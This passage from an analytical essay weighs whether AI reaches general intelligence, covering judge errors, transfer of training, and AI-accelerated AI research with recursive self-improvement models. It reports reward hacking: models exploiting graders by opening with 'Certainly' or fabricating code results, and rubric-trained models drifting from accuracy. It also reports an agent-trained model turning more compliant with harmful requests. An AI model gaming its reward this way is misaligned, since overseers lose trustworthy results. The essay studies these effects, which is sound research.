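Moving the model further than about K = log M therefore doesn't help, because the comparisons don't contain enough information to identify better answers. Because of the logarithm, extra data also helps little. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the possible gain by only 17%, and doubling the gain possible with 10,000 would take 10^16. The formula closely fitted experiments in which a 70-billion-parameter model stood in for human raters.

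The analysis assumes that developers choose all the comparisons in advance, without knowing which answers are good. If they instead collect new comparisons on the trained model's latest answers, each batch should allow some further progress. A learned judge can support a limited gain before it needs fresh information. That gain may be enough for AGI in many fields, since AGI only has to match skilled people. But a learned judge is still much worse than a proof checker, which stays accurate however long training lasts.

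### Errors the learner can exploit

The effect of a judge's errors depends on whether the learner can cause them. Suppose a checker accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, purely at random. A right answer then earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.2, a difference of 0.7 instead of 1. In general, random errors multiply the learning signal by

1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

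as *Checking the Checkers* explains. The model learns more slowly but still in the right direction. If the checker instead accepts every answer with a certain feature, the model can learn to produce that feature.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random and systematic grading errors on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Random errors delayed learning but hardly changed the final accuracy. Consistently rejecting right answers in one format had the same effect, because the model learned to avoid that format.

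Training with a checker that consistently accepted wrong answers did lasting harm. When any answer containing "Certainly" earned the reward, the model learned to open with that word. Its arithmetic stayed mostly correct, but accuracy stopped improving because nearly every answer earned full reward. When the word was "python", the model wrote imitation code with an invented result, and accuracy fell almost to zero. The checker's initial error rate did not predict the outcome, and accuracy could collapse even when the checker accepted very few wrong answers at the start.

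A judge with a fixed bias becomes less accurate at ranking answers as the learner improves. Suppose the judge adds three points to any answer that sounds confident. Early in training, two answers may differ by ten points in quality, so the judge still ranks them correctly. Later, most answers are good and differ by only one or two points, so the judge ranks a confident-sounding answer above a slightly better one that doesn't sound confident.

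Rubric training on realistic questions shows the problem growing. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions. In some runs GPT-4o-mini graded the answers, and in others the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B did. A panel of three leading models, which agree with human experts about as well as the experts agree with each other, then checked the grades. Every 25 steps, the team looked at the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met and counted how many the whole panel rejected:

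| Grader | Rejected by the panel, medicine | Rejected by the panel, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21% throughout | 19–28% throughout |

Both graders made the same kinds of mistakes. For example, they often accepted answers that met only half of a two-part requirement or were merely on the right topic. With the weaker grader, the medical model's score on HealthBench, an independent test, peaked at step 200. By step 450 the model had lost a quarter of its gain.

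With the better grader, judges that used the rubrics preferred the trained model to the original, but judges that saw no rubric preferred the original. Training had made the answers more complete but also less accurate, less concise and less relevant, probably because most of the criteria rewarded answers for including certain content.

A larger model doesn't necessarily exploit its judge's errors more than a smaller one does. Gao and colleagues found that models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best quality at almost the same distance from their starting points. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the share of rejected criteria in medicine rose by about 25 percentage points for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. In these experiments, longer training against the same judge caused the harm.

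Developers can detect and delay reward hacking. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria during training, and tracks hacking by comparing the training judge's scores with those of a stronger judge. This comparison requires a judge better than the one used in training. Experts can serve as that judge for work at the level of skilled people, but nobody could do so for work that even the best experts misjudge.

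### How far practice transfers

Since feedback for messy work is limited, premise 5 depends heavily on how much practice on checkable tasks helps elsewhere. Yin and colleagues trained copies of one base model, Qwen3-4B, on 5,000 prompts each and varied both the prompts and the reward. Their reward model had learned from human preferences and never saw a reference answer. The conversation scores are win rates against older versions of GPT-4, with another language model as the judge:

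| Prompts and reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, checker | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Questions from many fields, reference answers | 77.6% | 84.2% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
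| Questions from many fields, reward model | 78.6% | 78.0% | 47.8% | 73.7% |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training on mathematics raised the programming score by 24 points, though the problems included almost no programming. Training on conversation raised the programming score by the same amount and the mathematics score nearly as much. The most likely explanation is that almost any sensible reward brings out skills this base model already had, rather than that skill in mathematics transferred to programming. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of answers to about 20%, so better formatting doesn't account for the gain in mathematics. A checker still helped most on the hardest problems, those from AIME, where the score reached 14.3% after mathematics training and 11.7% after conversation training.

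Mathematics training improved conversational ability 45% as much as conversation training did by one measure and 71% as much by the other. More checkable data did not make up the difference. General-Reasoner-4B, whose developers used 46 times as many questions, drawn from many fields, reached only 30.3% on AlpacaEval 2. The comparison may favor conversation training, because its reward model probably rewards some of the same traits as the judging model. But conversation training still led, 77.0% to 62.8%, on a version of Arena-Hard that discounts length and formatting.

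Transfer was also uneven in other studies, but its direction differed. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), training on mathematics improved performance in all three other fields tested, while training on SQL, a language for querying databases, lowered performance in mathematics. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), performance in mathematics improved after training in any of four fields, but performance on logic and puzzles improved mainly after training on logic and puzzles. Some of the gains in mathematics may again come from skills the models had already learned in pretraining.

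Reinforcement learning at least does less damage to skills outside the training field than imitation. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics preserves a more balanced set of skills than fine-tuning on solutions, but that gains outside mathematics stay limited. In an extreme example from experiments by Yin and colleagues, fine-tuning on 5,000 worked mathematics solutions cut the model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a hard science test, from 43.4% to 10.1%, while reinforcement learning on mathematics left the score unchanged.

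The part of these gains that carries over seems to be a general approach to problems. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) tested models on mathematics after they had been trained only on synthetic tasks. The models carried over a tendency to work out a problem's structure, but they still needed training in mathematics to carry out the steps accurately. By analogy, a lawyer who learned to reason from mathematics would know how to break up a case but still make mistakes with the statutes.

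Training on final answers may not teach a model to rely on its written reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut a model's written reasoning short at different points and checked whether its answer changed. On 19 of 40 tasks, training made the answer depend less on the reasoning, though the dependence increased on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. Where the dependence ended up low, training the model to answer directly worked about as well. A model that has learned a shortcut for one task has probably learned little that it could use on another.

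Pachocki says there is "definite transfer" from mathematical reasoning to AI research. His reason is that many of OpenAI's best researchers trained in mathematics or other theoretical fields, which is evidence about people, not models. He also reports "very encouraging signs" that reinforcement learning scales in more general fields, but gives no measurements. OpenAI may well have such results, since most published transfer experiments use small models and a few thousand prompts.

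### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without stated rules or goals, is a public test of how the leading systems handle tasks that nobody has specified for them. To do well, a model has to explore, work out how the game behaves, infer what counts as winning and plan its moves. People can solve all of the games. Scores rose from almost nothing within a year:

| Reported in 2026 | Model | ARC Prize's standard software | Software that keeps the model's earlier reasoning |
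|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 | Below 1% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The spring figures come from The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, and Faisal reports those for December.

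Much of GPT-5.6 Sol's apparent failure to generalize to simple puzzle games came from software that lost the model's earlier reasoning and history. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's surprise that the model had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics but did badly at these games. Its score tripled once the software retained its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories instead of losing them. In one game, where no leading model had got past the first level with the standard software, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's settings.

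The results show that a model trained heavily on checkable tasks can cope when it isn't told the goal. They are weaker evidence that training on mathematics or programming produced this ability, because outsiders don't know whether OpenAI also trained Astra on similar games, or how much of the improvement came from pretraining. The games' hidden goals are also exact, and a wrong move has no consequences outside the game.

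Ordinary work is messier than games. OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, but EconoTimes (2026) reports that the company gave no result for Astra on GDPval, its test of professional tasks. Astra's results on games are therefore weak evidence of whether it could manage a team or draft a contract that holds up in court.

### Learning on the job

People become good at a job partly by doing it, and they often learn from a handful of examples. Reinforcement learning may need millions of attempts. It also stops when training ends, which is why Sutton and Javed want agents that keep learning.

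Pachocki agrees that continual learning is the goal but says present methods are already aimed at it. He points to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from the examples, instructions and results in its context, without any change to its parameters. In his view, in-context learning needs even less data than reinforcement learning on the task, and the purpose of reinforcement learning is to improve models' ability to learn in context. The cost of training would then matter much less, because developers would pay it once and the model could learn new tasks at little further cost.

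Results on ARC-AGI-3 support him within a single game, where Astra usually needed fewer actions than people did. More reasoning also reduced both the number of actions and the cost. ARC Prize reports that Astra scored 62.7% for about $26,000 at its highest reasoning setting, compared with 38.6% for about $48,000 at the medium setting. Leaving aside what Astra's original training required, these results contradict the sceptics' claim that a trained model needs far more practice than a person to master an unfamiliar task of this kind.

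A job lasts far longer than a game, and an agent that handles a million tokens each working day accumulates about 250 million in a year, so it has to keep choosing what to summarize and what to look up. The entry by Alexis Fox and coauthors that won ARC Prize's 2026 paper competition gives a model a complete record of what it has seen and done that the model can search by writing code. Such a record can easily preserve the fact that a client dislikes phone calls. It is less clear that notes can replace the skill a surgeon or negotiator gains from years of practice, which people find hard to put into words. If notes can't replace it, Sutton and Javed are right that the model's parameters must keep changing, and each change would need feedback from work where good feedback is scarce.

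## Whether improvement compounds when AI does AI research

AI research is skilled work too, and it gets better feedback than most professions. A short training run shows within hours whether a change lowered the loss, and a benchmark scores the finished model. AI that can do this work can improve its successors without training them on its own answers. It might find a faster training algorithm, clean up a dataset or design an experiment that explains a failed run. R-Zero got worse after three rounds because only its own votes checked its answers, so its decline is weak evidence about AI research, where measurements usually expose bad ideas.

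The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for this loop in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026), a mathematical study of the loop, traces the idea to him.

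The argument leaves out how large each improvement is. If the second machine is 10% better than the first, the third is 1% better than the second, and each later gain is a tenth of the one before, no machine will ever be much more than 11% better than the first. Good's argument also starts with a machine far beyond AGI, whereas on the road to AGI the loop has to work with systems that do only part of the research.

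### A simple growth model

Two effects pull against each other in research. More effort finds more ideas, but people tend to find the easy ones first. Let A be research efficiency, meaning how much capability developers get from a given amount of computing power, and let E be research effort. A standard economic model is then

growth rate of A = c × E^λ / A^β

Here λ measures the returns to effort. At λ = 1, twice the effort gives twice the speed, and λ is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. β measures how fast ideas get harder to find, and c is a constant. When people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. When AI does all of it, a gain in efficiency yields more AI research from the same chips, so E can grow in step with A. Putting A in place of E gives

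growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, each improvement speeds up the next. With β = 1 and λ = 1.2, every doubling of A takes 0.87 times as long as the last. With λ = 0.7, it takes 1.23 times as long. If the first doubling takes a year, the later ones take this many months:

| λ (with β = 1) | 2nd doubling | 3rd doubling | 10th doubling | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
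| 1.2 | 10.4 | 9.1 | 3.4 | 70 |
| 1.0 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 120 |
| 0.7 | 14.8 | 18.2 | 78 | 363 |

With λ = 1.2, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the formula gives infinite efficiency after about 7.7 years. That is impossible in a real system, so the model must stop being accurate before then. With λ = 0.7, AI still does all the research and efficiency still grows without limit, but each doubling takes longer than the last. The two cases look similar for the first couple of years, and measurements of AI progress are noisy, so they would be hard to tell apart early on.

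### The limit set by experiments

So far the model treats effort as labor alone. But researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use chips. Kwa (2026), an analysis by a METR researcher, cites a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group:

research speedup = (labor speedup)^0.55 × (increase in computing power)^0.45

With unlimited experiments, the exponent of 1.2 is above β = 1 and the loop would explode. If the supply of chips is fixed, experiments are limited and only AI labor grows with A. The exponent then shrinks to 1.2 × 0.55 = 0.66, which is below β, so each doubling takes 1.27 times as long as the last.

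Better algorithms partly relieve this limit because they reduce the computing power a given experiment needs. If that requirement fell in proportion to A for every experiment, the exponent would return to 1.2. But researchers often need to test ideas at the size of the newest models, which keep growing. Companies also keep buying chips. Kwa puts the growth in computing power at threefold a year, which by this formula makes research about 1.6 times faster each year with no help from AI. That growth depends on spending, so it is part of the loop only to the extent that better AI attracts more money.

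The formula also assumes, perhaps too optimistically, that enough labor can make up for any shortage of chips. The strictest alternative assumes that the scarcest input determines the pace of progress. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and nothing can replace the other half, even instant coding only doubles output. Kwa argues that this strict version is wrong for coding, because Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and they would have little reason to write so much if their other work set a hard limit. His argument doesn't cover a shortage of chips, which is the more worrying limit.

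### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The closest look at a real loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic invited the evaluators in, as Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report. METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but did accept free use of Anthropic's models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures:

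| Quantity | METR's estimate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of improvement on well-specified tasks, relative to March 2024–October 2025 | About 2 times | 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise METR |
| Growth of Anthropic's benchmark index since October 2025, relative to before | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% confidence interval) |
| The same, with models from all developers | 1.4 times | – |
| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | About 80% | "Substantially uncertain" |

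The index is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. A rate of 1.9 means that the company made about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give rates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR suggests that the figure for all developers may be lower because Anthropic's index understated the company's earlier progress or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

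If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. People are still essential. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

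Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. The redactions cover intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Estimating λ and β would require much the same data. METR, which had access to the redacted evidence, writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

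Other details of the process affect how far to trust the result. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR notes that it could lose future access if it criticizes redactions. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, describes the general problem that evidence about automated AI research comes almost entirely from what companies choose to release and is too thin to detect an intelligence explosion in advance or rule one out.

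Anthropic was more cautious in public than in private. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private central estimate was just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

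The result was higher than some close observers had predicted. Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz was not surprised, since people at the companies had been describing fast progress for some time.

### Other explanations of the faster trend

The public data also fit an explanation that does not involve coding agents. Responding to METR's report, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models showed a similar change only in late 2025. Nobody credits coding agents for the first change, because agents in 2024 were not good enough. The pace of progress at the industry's frontier has not doubled twice,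 so the second change may be the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning reaching Anthropic a year later.

If so, the acceleration supports premises 2 (better signals) and 3 (new ability) more than premise 4. METR's position is partly compatible with this, since METR allows that something other than AI helped start the acceleration and gives AI most of the credit only for the current pace. Its reasons for giving AI that credit are redacted.

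A one-time jump could also be mistaken for a faster rate of progress. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph to show a sudden gain with the Mythos models and then progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, and found that this fits quite well. That rate would still be a substantial acceleration, but smaller than METR's headline figure.

If AI tools truly made every researcher twice as productive but then stopped improving, progress would speed up once without compounding. Compounding requires the rate of progress to keep rising, and a single year of data with two roughly straight trends cannot show that.

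The growth model gives a reason to think that even holding progress at twice its old rate takes ever more help from AI. Twice the progress uses up the easy ideas twice as fast, so research effort has to grow at twice its old exponential rate. If hiring and new chips used to double effort every year, effort must now quadruple every year, and AI has to supply the extra doubling. Anthropic's faster pace may therefore depend on AI that keeps improving, even if the pace has stopped rising.

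### From twice the progress to ten times the labor

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses this reasoning to estimate how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. The inference has three steps:

1. A model's capability depends on training compute as well as on better algorithms. Training compute did not grow faster than before, so algorithms must have improved by more than twice their old rate, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. Allowing for uncertainty about the speedup and AI's share of it, Cotra uses 2 to 3.
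2. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally and only labor speeds up, then the labor speedup is the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times.
3. After months of faster progress, the remaining ideas are harder to find. The speedup needed today is therefore higher still, at maybe 10 times.

Cotra compares this to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. The gain is much larger than a team of ten would bring, because ten people don't get ten times as much done as one.

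The first step can be made exact. If algorithms supply a share s of ordinary progress and total progress speeds up g times, then

speedup in algorithms = 1 + (g − 1)/s

For g = 2, this gives 3 if algorithms supply half of ordinary progress and 2.5 if they supply two thirds, which matches Cotra's range. With a share of one half, the first two steps give

| Overall speedup from AI | Speedup in algorithms | Speedup in labor |
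|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.8 times (80% of a doubling) | 2.6 times | 6.8 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 therefore becomes about 2.6 to 25 for labor, before the third step, so the 10 is better read as one point in a very wide range than as a measurement.

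The exact weight on labor matters less. With Greenblatt's 0.55 in place of Cotra's 0.5, tripling the rate at which algorithms improve takes 7.4 times the labor instead of 9. A larger uncertainty is whether the number of chips for experiments also grew faster than before, since METR's finding concerns training compute. If Anthropic had 1.5 times as much computing power for experiments as the old trend would have given it, 6 times the labor would be enough. But if extra labor is a poor substitute for experiments, tripling the rate takes more than 9 times the labor.

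More direct estimates from earlier in 2026 are lower. In a March poll of 130 research staff, reported in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the median respondent claimed about four times the output they would have had without AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guessed that the real figure was about 1.55. Kwa worked from the eightfold rise in code. If coding was half the job and the other half got no faster, researchers' total output rose by

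8^0.5 ≈ 2.83 times

That figure is right only if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In an early-2025 trial, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI, though with a wide margin of error. People also use AI to write code they wouldn't have written by hand. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Kwa estimates the gain at about 2.5 times, and says that others at METR disagree.

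| Period | Basis | Labor speedup |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Anthropic staff poll | 4 times |
| April 2026 | Redwood Research's guess | 1.55 times |
| April–June 2026 | Kwa, from code output | About 2.5 times |
| Autumn 2026 | Cotra, from overall progress | About 10 times |
| Autumn 2026 | Informal staff reports that Cotra mentions | About 12 times |

Cotra finds it encouraging that the last two figures agree. But staff had put their speedup at 4 when outside estimates were nearer 2, and developers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them by about 20%. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and gave the company's staff survey little weight for similar reasons. AI improved quickly between spring and autumn, so the speedup has probably risen well above 2.5, but the evidence for a tenfold gain is weak. The size of the speedup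 matters a great deal because, if acceleration compounds, Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

### Why the loop might die out

The writer and technologist Ramez Naam has long argued that diminishing returns will prevent an explosion, because designing a mind may get harder faster than the designer gets smarter. Suppose a mind twice as capable takes four times as much work to design. A designer that works twice as fast would still need twice as long to design it, so each generation would take longer than the last. This is the λ < β case. Chip design is a partial precedent. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, and the result was steady growth. But people still did most of the thinking, and the question here is what happens as AI takes over that too.

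Burtsev's model shows what to measure. It borrows the idea of a reproduction number from the study of epidemics:

R = χ × a / σ

Here a is how strongly a small gain in AI capability raises research productivity, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing and reaches the next model, and σ is how fast further progress gets harder. A small improvement leads to larger ones if R is above 1 and fades if R is below 1. When every gain reaches the next model, R in the growth model above is λ/β, which is 1.2 in the first example and 0.7 in the second. If slow human review let only half of the gains through, R in the first example would fall to 0.6. METR's *Notes* include an economic analysis of the same question by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, and Burtsev credits Cunningham and colleagues with a closely related threshold.

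Progress can be fast without R being above 1. In Burtsev's basic model, a company that doubles its budget moves faster without changing R, because the extra effort both finds ideas and uses them up faster. A loop with R just above 1 may also look like ordinary progress at first. The time an improvement takes to reach the next model limits growth too. If R is 1.5 and this takes six months, the advantage can grow by at most half every six months, however much research the company does.

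Improvement can also compound for a while and then stop. In one version of the model, capability x has a ceiling of 1 under the current way of building AI, and difficulty rises as σ = 2/(1 − x). Burtsev places AGI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8, purely for illustration. If χ × a stays at 5, R is 2.5 at the start, 1.25 at AGI and 0.5 at superintelligence, so compounding stops at x = 0.6, where R falls to 1. A new kind of architecture could raise the ceiling. In this example the loop carries AI to AGI without producing the explosion that Good expected, but the claim about AGI requires only that the loop reach AGI.

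Companies also learn from one another. Suppose two labs each have an R of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's. The combined figure is 1.1, so together they could sustain a loop that neither could sustain alone. Anthropic's redactions, which are meant to keep useful information from competitors, would lower the combined figure.

The critic Eryk Salvaggio doubts that there is a "self" in self-improvement. His objection has some force, because a Claude model that writes training code doesn't change its own parameters, and its successor is a different model that people decided to build. Burtsev avoids the problem by treating the whole research organization, including its staff and chips, as the thing that improves. On that definition, improvement can compound with people still involved. But if their judgment is what limits progress, the loop can't run much faster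 than they can think.

### Improving together with people

Jason Weston, who coauthored *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, and Jakob Foerster argued in 2025 for "co-improvement", in which developers train AI specifically to do research with people, from choosing ideas to running experiments. They expect this to be safer than removing people from the research, and faster because fully autonomous self-improvement may take a long time to achieve.

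Whether co-improvement is faster depends on what people contribute. In its April description of its Mythos Preview model, which Kwa quotes, Anthropic said the acceleration was mainly in engineering rather than "research judgment". While that remains true, AI that helps people make better decisions should speed up research more than AI that works alone. But if people must do a tenth of the work and can't do it any faster, the whole process can't become more than ten times as fast. Co-improvement therefore looks like a good way to reach AGI, but a less promising way to make fast progress afterwards. Its advocates might reply that a limit on speed is part of what makes it safer.

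### Agents that train a model

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) publicly tested part of the self-improvement loop in *RSI Arena*. They gave ten AI agents, each running on a different leading model, six days to turn the same NVIDIA base model, with about 30 billion parameters, into a useful assistant. Each agent chose the data, wrote the training code and picked the final version. It had $300 for calls to the model it ran on and 1,000 GPU-hours on a shared cluster, where it had to wait in line for chips. Every agent also had to teach the base model to end its answers, which it had never learned to do.

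All ten agents succeeded. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, closing a median of 76% of the gap between the base model and NVIDIA's assistant across 12 benchmarks. In blind comparisons, people slightly preferred NVIDIA's assistant to Astra's, but the two were level after adjusting for length and formatting. The agents mostly used familiar methods, such as fine-tuning on public examples of instructions and answers. Using more computing didn't reliably help. Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 19 GPU-hours, and people rated its model above those of two agents that had used about 1,000 GPU-hours each.

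In a second stage, each agent received people's votes on its model and had three more days to improve it. Eight of the ten models improved relative to NVIDIA's. The median gain was 28 rating points, and a lead of that size corresponds to winning about 54% of the time. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash improved its model most, from an expected 23% of votes against NVIDIA's to 45%, while the model's typical answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. The ratings and expected vote shares already adjust for style, and a 61-token answer may have been too short to be useful.

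Benchmark scores hardly changed in the second stage, and the changes had no clear relation to those in people's ratings. One model became much more likely to help with harmful requests, since the task had not mentioned safety.

The experiment shows that agents can run an entire post-training project and learn from users. It doesn't test compounding, because the assistants they built were far weaker than the agents themselves and never trained a successor. The agents were also using published methods to catch up with a version that NVIDIA had already built. Progress at the frontier depends on finding new methods, which is harder.

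### Does this loop need superhuman feedback?

Both stages of *RSI Arena* used ordinary signals (benchmarks and visitors' votes), as does most AI research. For example, anyone can see which of two training runs ended with the lower loss. These measurements are fast and take few enough resources that thousands of agents can use them at once. AI could therefore improve AI for a long time even if premise 1 were false and human feedback set no important limit.

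Ordinary measurement becomes less reliable when many agents use it. On a benchmark of 500 questions, a model that gets half of them right has a random error of about 2.2 percentage points. If 1,000 agents each try a worthless change, the luckiest will appear to have gained about seven points. Retesting the winner on fresh questions removes this false gain, but it requires more questions and computing power. Results on small models can also fail to carry over to large ones, as Wen and colleagues found when they tried a method on a production model. A full-scale training run is too expensive to repeat for every idea.

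Better-than-human judgment would help most in choosing which experiments deserve that expense. An AI might learn this judgment from past experiments. Small experiments could supply millions of results, but full-scale runs supply only a few a year, so learning which small results will hold up at scale may remain slow.

The loop also needs a way to measure improvement. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and METR warns that models are nearing the maximum scores on Anthropic's benchmarks. In the first stage of *RSI Arena*, the model with the best score on competition mathematics ranked eighth of ten in people's ratings, and the longer answer won 72% of the votes that had a winner. A lab that optimized hard enough for either measure would get models that are better at mathematics or give longer answers, but not necessarily models with more general intelligence. Up to the level of AGI,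 skilled people can correct the measure, though slowly and at some cost.

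## Whether another route could reach general intelligence

If another route also leads to AGI, neither superhuman feedback nor self-improvement is necessary. One candidate is pretraining, which is already part of every large language model. It might improve so much that reinforcement learning only has to turn the result into a usable assistant. Other candidates would replace language-model training with a different way of learning.

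### The case for better prediction

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, makes the strongest argument for pretraining. He writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI's many techniques are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from the simpler process of training a compressor on a very large body of data.

Predicting text and compressing it are the same task. Storing a token the model gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and one with probability 1/1,000 takes about ten. Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) that pretraining loss uses natural logarithms, so dividing it by 0.693 converts it to bits. GPT-3.5, with a loss of 0.99, would compress 1,000 tokens to about 1,430 bits, compared with about 1,100 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which has a loss of 0.761. A model can save those bits only by learning regularities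 in the text, from spelling to how an algorithm works.

Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's private code, which the models can't have memorized from the internet. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on a discussion among OpenAI staff, quotes their joke that a model "is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a company's shared store of code).

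The table compares some of these losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first two losses come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The other figures come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on both companies' data.

| OpenAI model | Loss of its base model | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
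| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | – |

### What the scores credit to each stage

The best evidence for reinforcement learning comes from comparing GPT-4o and o3. Their base models predict text almost equally well, yet o3 scores 22 points higher on Anthropic's version of an index created by the research group Epoch AI. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. The two models score 128 and 147 on Epoch AI's original index, so the difference doesn't depend on Anthropic's version. Similarly, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet released between June 2024 and February 2025 had the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to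 140.5.

Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and concludes that nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from training after pretraining. Epoch AI found that the best capability score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared.

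Progress did not speed up on WeirdML V2, one of the four measures in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*. WeirdML V2 gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. Some of the gains on the other measures may therefore depend on the tests resembling the training.

GPT-4.5 is evidence for pretraining. OpenAI did not train it to reason at length, but it scores 10 points above GPT-4o with a loss only 0.028 lower. If every 0.028 drop in loss added 10 points, the drop from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra would have added about 50, even without better reinforcement learning, but the score rose by only 27. A given drop in loss therefore does not bring a fixed gain in capability, at least on this index, whose points may not represent equal steps in ability.

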